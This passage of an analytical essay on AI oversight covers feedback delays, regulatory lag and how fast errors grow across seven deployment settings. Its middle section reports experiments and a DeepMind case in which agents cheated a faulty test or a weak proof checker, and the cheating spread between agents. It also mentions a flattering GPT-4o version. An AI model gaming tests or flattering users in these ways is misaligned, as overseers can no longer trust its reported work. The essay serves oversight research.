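The corrections described earlier took longer, about three days for the flattering version of GPT-4o and 34 days for Claude Code's default effort setting. All of these cases became public because something had gone wrong, so they may not be typical.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident. If that takes two weeks, the regulator may not hear of the incident until 17 days after it happened in New York, or 29 days in California. The report doesn't correct the problem, and the investigation still has to begin.

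New legal obligations take far longer to take effect. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. According to Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, its main requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Those dates are 40 months and four years after the Act became law.

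Liu defines "governance lag" as the delay, and the mismatch in ability, between a change in how people use AI and an institutional response that can deal with its effects. Announcements and preliminary consultations don't end the lag under this definition. Liu divides the lag into the time before officials can see an effect, the time before institutions act on it, and the time before help reaches the people affected. The article is about robots, but this breakdown applies more widely. Coverage matters as well as speed, because a regulator that receives reports from a fifth of deployments can respond quickly to those and still miss most of the problem.

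Liu proposes agreeing on responses in advance and starting them automatically when a measured effect passes a set level. This would shorten the institutional part of the lag, because people would already have decided what to do, but it would not help with effects that nobody measures.

### How fast cheating spreads between agents

An overseer also needs to know how quickly errors multiply, but researchers have seldom measured this in groups of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed, and told them not to write code just to pass it. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest.

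When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later, doubling about every two rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Imitation of the planted agent can't explain all of this, because that agent had only six neighbours, far fewer than 11 percent of the network. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six teammates submit honest code and fail. The faulty test may have started much of the cheating by itself, and a strict but mistaken check could do the same in a real company.

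Warnings helped most when they came before the system had approved the cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 percent after three rounds. In smaller teams, after a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, but 82 percent did if it was recorded as accepted. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96 to 68 percent. An automated test accepts code immediately, and a person's warning usually comes later, so real overseers would often be warning agents about cheats that had already been accepted.

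Many agents still cheated even when a reviewer rejected earlier cheats promptly and accurately. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Hiding that code might work better, though Vaid did not test this in the reviewer experiment.

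Restarting agents may also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39 percent. In the large networks, where no submission was labelled as accepted, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

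The spread also depends on the model. The network experiments used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the same kind of problem outside the networks, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, a hundred agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures, and a weak checker tested only whether their proofs compiled. The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to fool the checker, according to Pixel Magazine's *Deepmind encheu uma sala com 100 agentes de IA* (2026). Constantin's *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026) reports that the trick spread in 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, and a quarter reported the cheating. If all 14 cheats took up the trick within the 27 minutes, their number doubled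 about every seven minutes. An overseer who checked once an hour could have seen nothing until the spread was over. But most of the agents never cheated, so cheating that spreads fast doesn't always spread to the whole group.

### Delay measured in doubling times

Suppose an error doubles every D hours and a correction takes effect after T hours. By then the error has grown by a factor of

2^(T/D)

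An overseer with a short feedback delay can have a much bigger problem than one with a long delay if errors grow faster. An error that doubles every month grows by about 18 percent during a delay of a week, while one that doubles every ten minutes becomes 64 times as large during a delay of an hour.

The ratio of delay to doubling time also determines whether gradual correction can work. By the earlier limit for self-growing errors, corrections in proportion to the error fail once the delay reaches about 1.44 doubling times, which is about three rounds in Vaid's networks. An overseer who read the record after every round and changed the agents' instructions before the next would be well within this limit, while one who looked only at the finished work, after five rounds, would be outside it. The comparison is rough, because a share of 30 percent would exceed 100 percent if it doubled twice.

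Beyond the limit, an overseer has to stop the process instead of adjusting it. For example, a team could pause all the agents, repair the faulty test, clear the shared record and start again. Stopping works at any ratio as long as the agents have done nothing irreversible.

For errors that don't grow, the ratio has little meaning, and overcorrection is the main danger.

### Seven settings compared

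The table lists seven settings from most to least at risk. M marks a value that researchers or companies have measured or that a law sets, and E marks an estimate. Most measured values come from a single product, incident or experiment each, so values elsewhere could be very different.

| Setting | Delay | Growth of errors | Strength of reaction | Can the actions be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
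| Large groups of agents | About a day after discovery (M) | Doubling every two rounds (M), possibly within minutes (E) | Strong: stopping the whole group (E) | Mostly, if the work stays inside the group (E) |
| Automated purchasing or pricing | Minutes to a day for prices, days to weeks for deliveries (E) | Fast when agents react to each other (E) | Too strong in ordering experiments (M) | Often not (E) |
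| Unattended runs of a day or more | Half a day to several days (E) | Doubling within hours if later work builds on the error (E) | One large correction at each review (E) | Mostly, until results leave the system (E) |
| Regulation | 3 to 15 days for a report, over three years for some rules (M) | Over months or years (E) | Weak for long periods, then large steps (E) | Only slowly (E) |
| Retraining between versions | Weeks to months (E) | Slow (E) | Strong (E) | Yes, if the old version is still available (M) |
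| Network management | About seven seconds (M) | Little growth without the controllers (E) | Fixed steps every five seconds (M) | Settings yes, lost connections no (E) |
| Interactive coding | Median turn of 45 seconds (M) | Slow, since agents repair many errors (E) | Interruptions in 5 to 9 percent of turns (M) | Nearly always (E) |

Large groups of agents are most at risk because their errors can multiply many times before anyone reacts. If a round took an hour, a day's delay would span about 12 doubling times, and cheating would reach every agent inclined to copy it long before anyone corrected it. The harm may still be modest if people can discard the work.

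Actions in automated purchasing and pricing are harder to reverse, as the beer game and Knight Capital's losses showed. Prices can also keep rising. Suppose one shop's agent always sets its price 20 percent above a rival's, and the rival's agent matches it. If both update every hour, the price doubles in about four hours and is nearly 80 times as high after a day. A simple price ceiling would stop this, which is one reason to rank this setting below large groups of agents. Such deployments are also still rare. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, and finance and e-commerce for no more than a few percent each. The ranking is by risk per deployment, so a common setting with a low rank could still cause more total harm than a rare one ranked higher.

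Unattended runs vary more than any other setting. Most of an agent's errors don't grow, and the agent repairs many of them. But if an error doubles every ten hours, as in the earlier examples, an overnight delay of twelve hours is 1.2 doubling times, just inside the limit for gradual correction. A 62-hour run from 6 p.m. Friday to 8 a.m. Monday is 6.2 doubling times, far outside that limit. Leaving such an agent alone over a weekend is much more dangerous than leaving it overnight, unless it works on a separate copy that the team can discard.

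Regulation has the longest delay. At METR's latest pace, task horizons would double about 11 times in the 40 months between the AI Act becoming law and its first rules for high-risk systems taking effect. But greater capability doesn't necessarily mean more harm, and companies' faster feedback loops deal with many errors in the meantime, so regulation is less at risk than settings where those loops are too slow. Its usual problem is that rules lag behind the technology; lawmakers revise them too seldom to cause rapid swings.

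Retraining is more likely to produce swings, because developers make large changes to qualities such as warmth and may wait weeks to learn how users respond. It ranks lower because these errors mostly do not grow and the company can often restore an earlier version. The danger would increase if developers trained new models on the output of old ones. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that errors and biases could then compound with each generation. The order of regulation and retraining is debatable, since no one has measured how fast errors grow in either.

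Network management controllers may well be more prone to oscillation than any others in the table, as the radio-cell model suggests. But their swings are limited, and engineers can see them within seconds. A network that carries emergency calls should rank higher. Interactive coding ranks last because a person is usually nearby and can restore the code.

### When slow oversight is safer

Reviewers who react quickly to an agent's violations are often reacting to chance. Suppose an agent breaks a minor rule in 5 percent of its actions and takes 20 actions a day. By chance alone, it breaks the rule at least twice on 26 percent of days and never on 36 percent. A reviewer who tightens the instructions after two violations and loosens them after a clean day would change them on more than 60 percent of days, even though the agent's underlying rate hadn't changed. The typical random error in the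 measured rate falls from about 4.9 percentage points for one day to 2.2 for a working week of 100 actions. If the violations are easy to undo, it is probably worth waiting a week for the more accurate measurement.

Slow reviews also give agents time to repair their own errors, and each report already reflects the last correction, which is the advantage Ferrell's operators gained by waiting.

Waiting is hardest to justify when harm can spread. Kolt and colleagues argue that intervening early with limited information may prevent harm that a later, better-informed intervention no longer could, and they compare this to closing borders before a disease has spread. They also doubt that manual oversight can cover very large numbers of systems, and think automated oversight may become necessary despite its faults. Vaid's results support intervening early, since warnings worked far better before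 the cheat had been accepted in the record.

An overseer can combine the two approaches by stopping the agent quickly and changing its rules slowly. For the two shops, an automatic limit could freeze any price that has doubled within a day, and the owner could take a week to decide on a better pricing rule. A false alarm would lose some sales, but the rule would not swing back and forth.

Human approval before an action is best kept for the few actions that cannot be undone. Anthropic advises against laws that require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits from light rules, but its figures do suggest that oversight could take less work. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible and software can recognise them reliably, a person would have to approve only about one action in 125.
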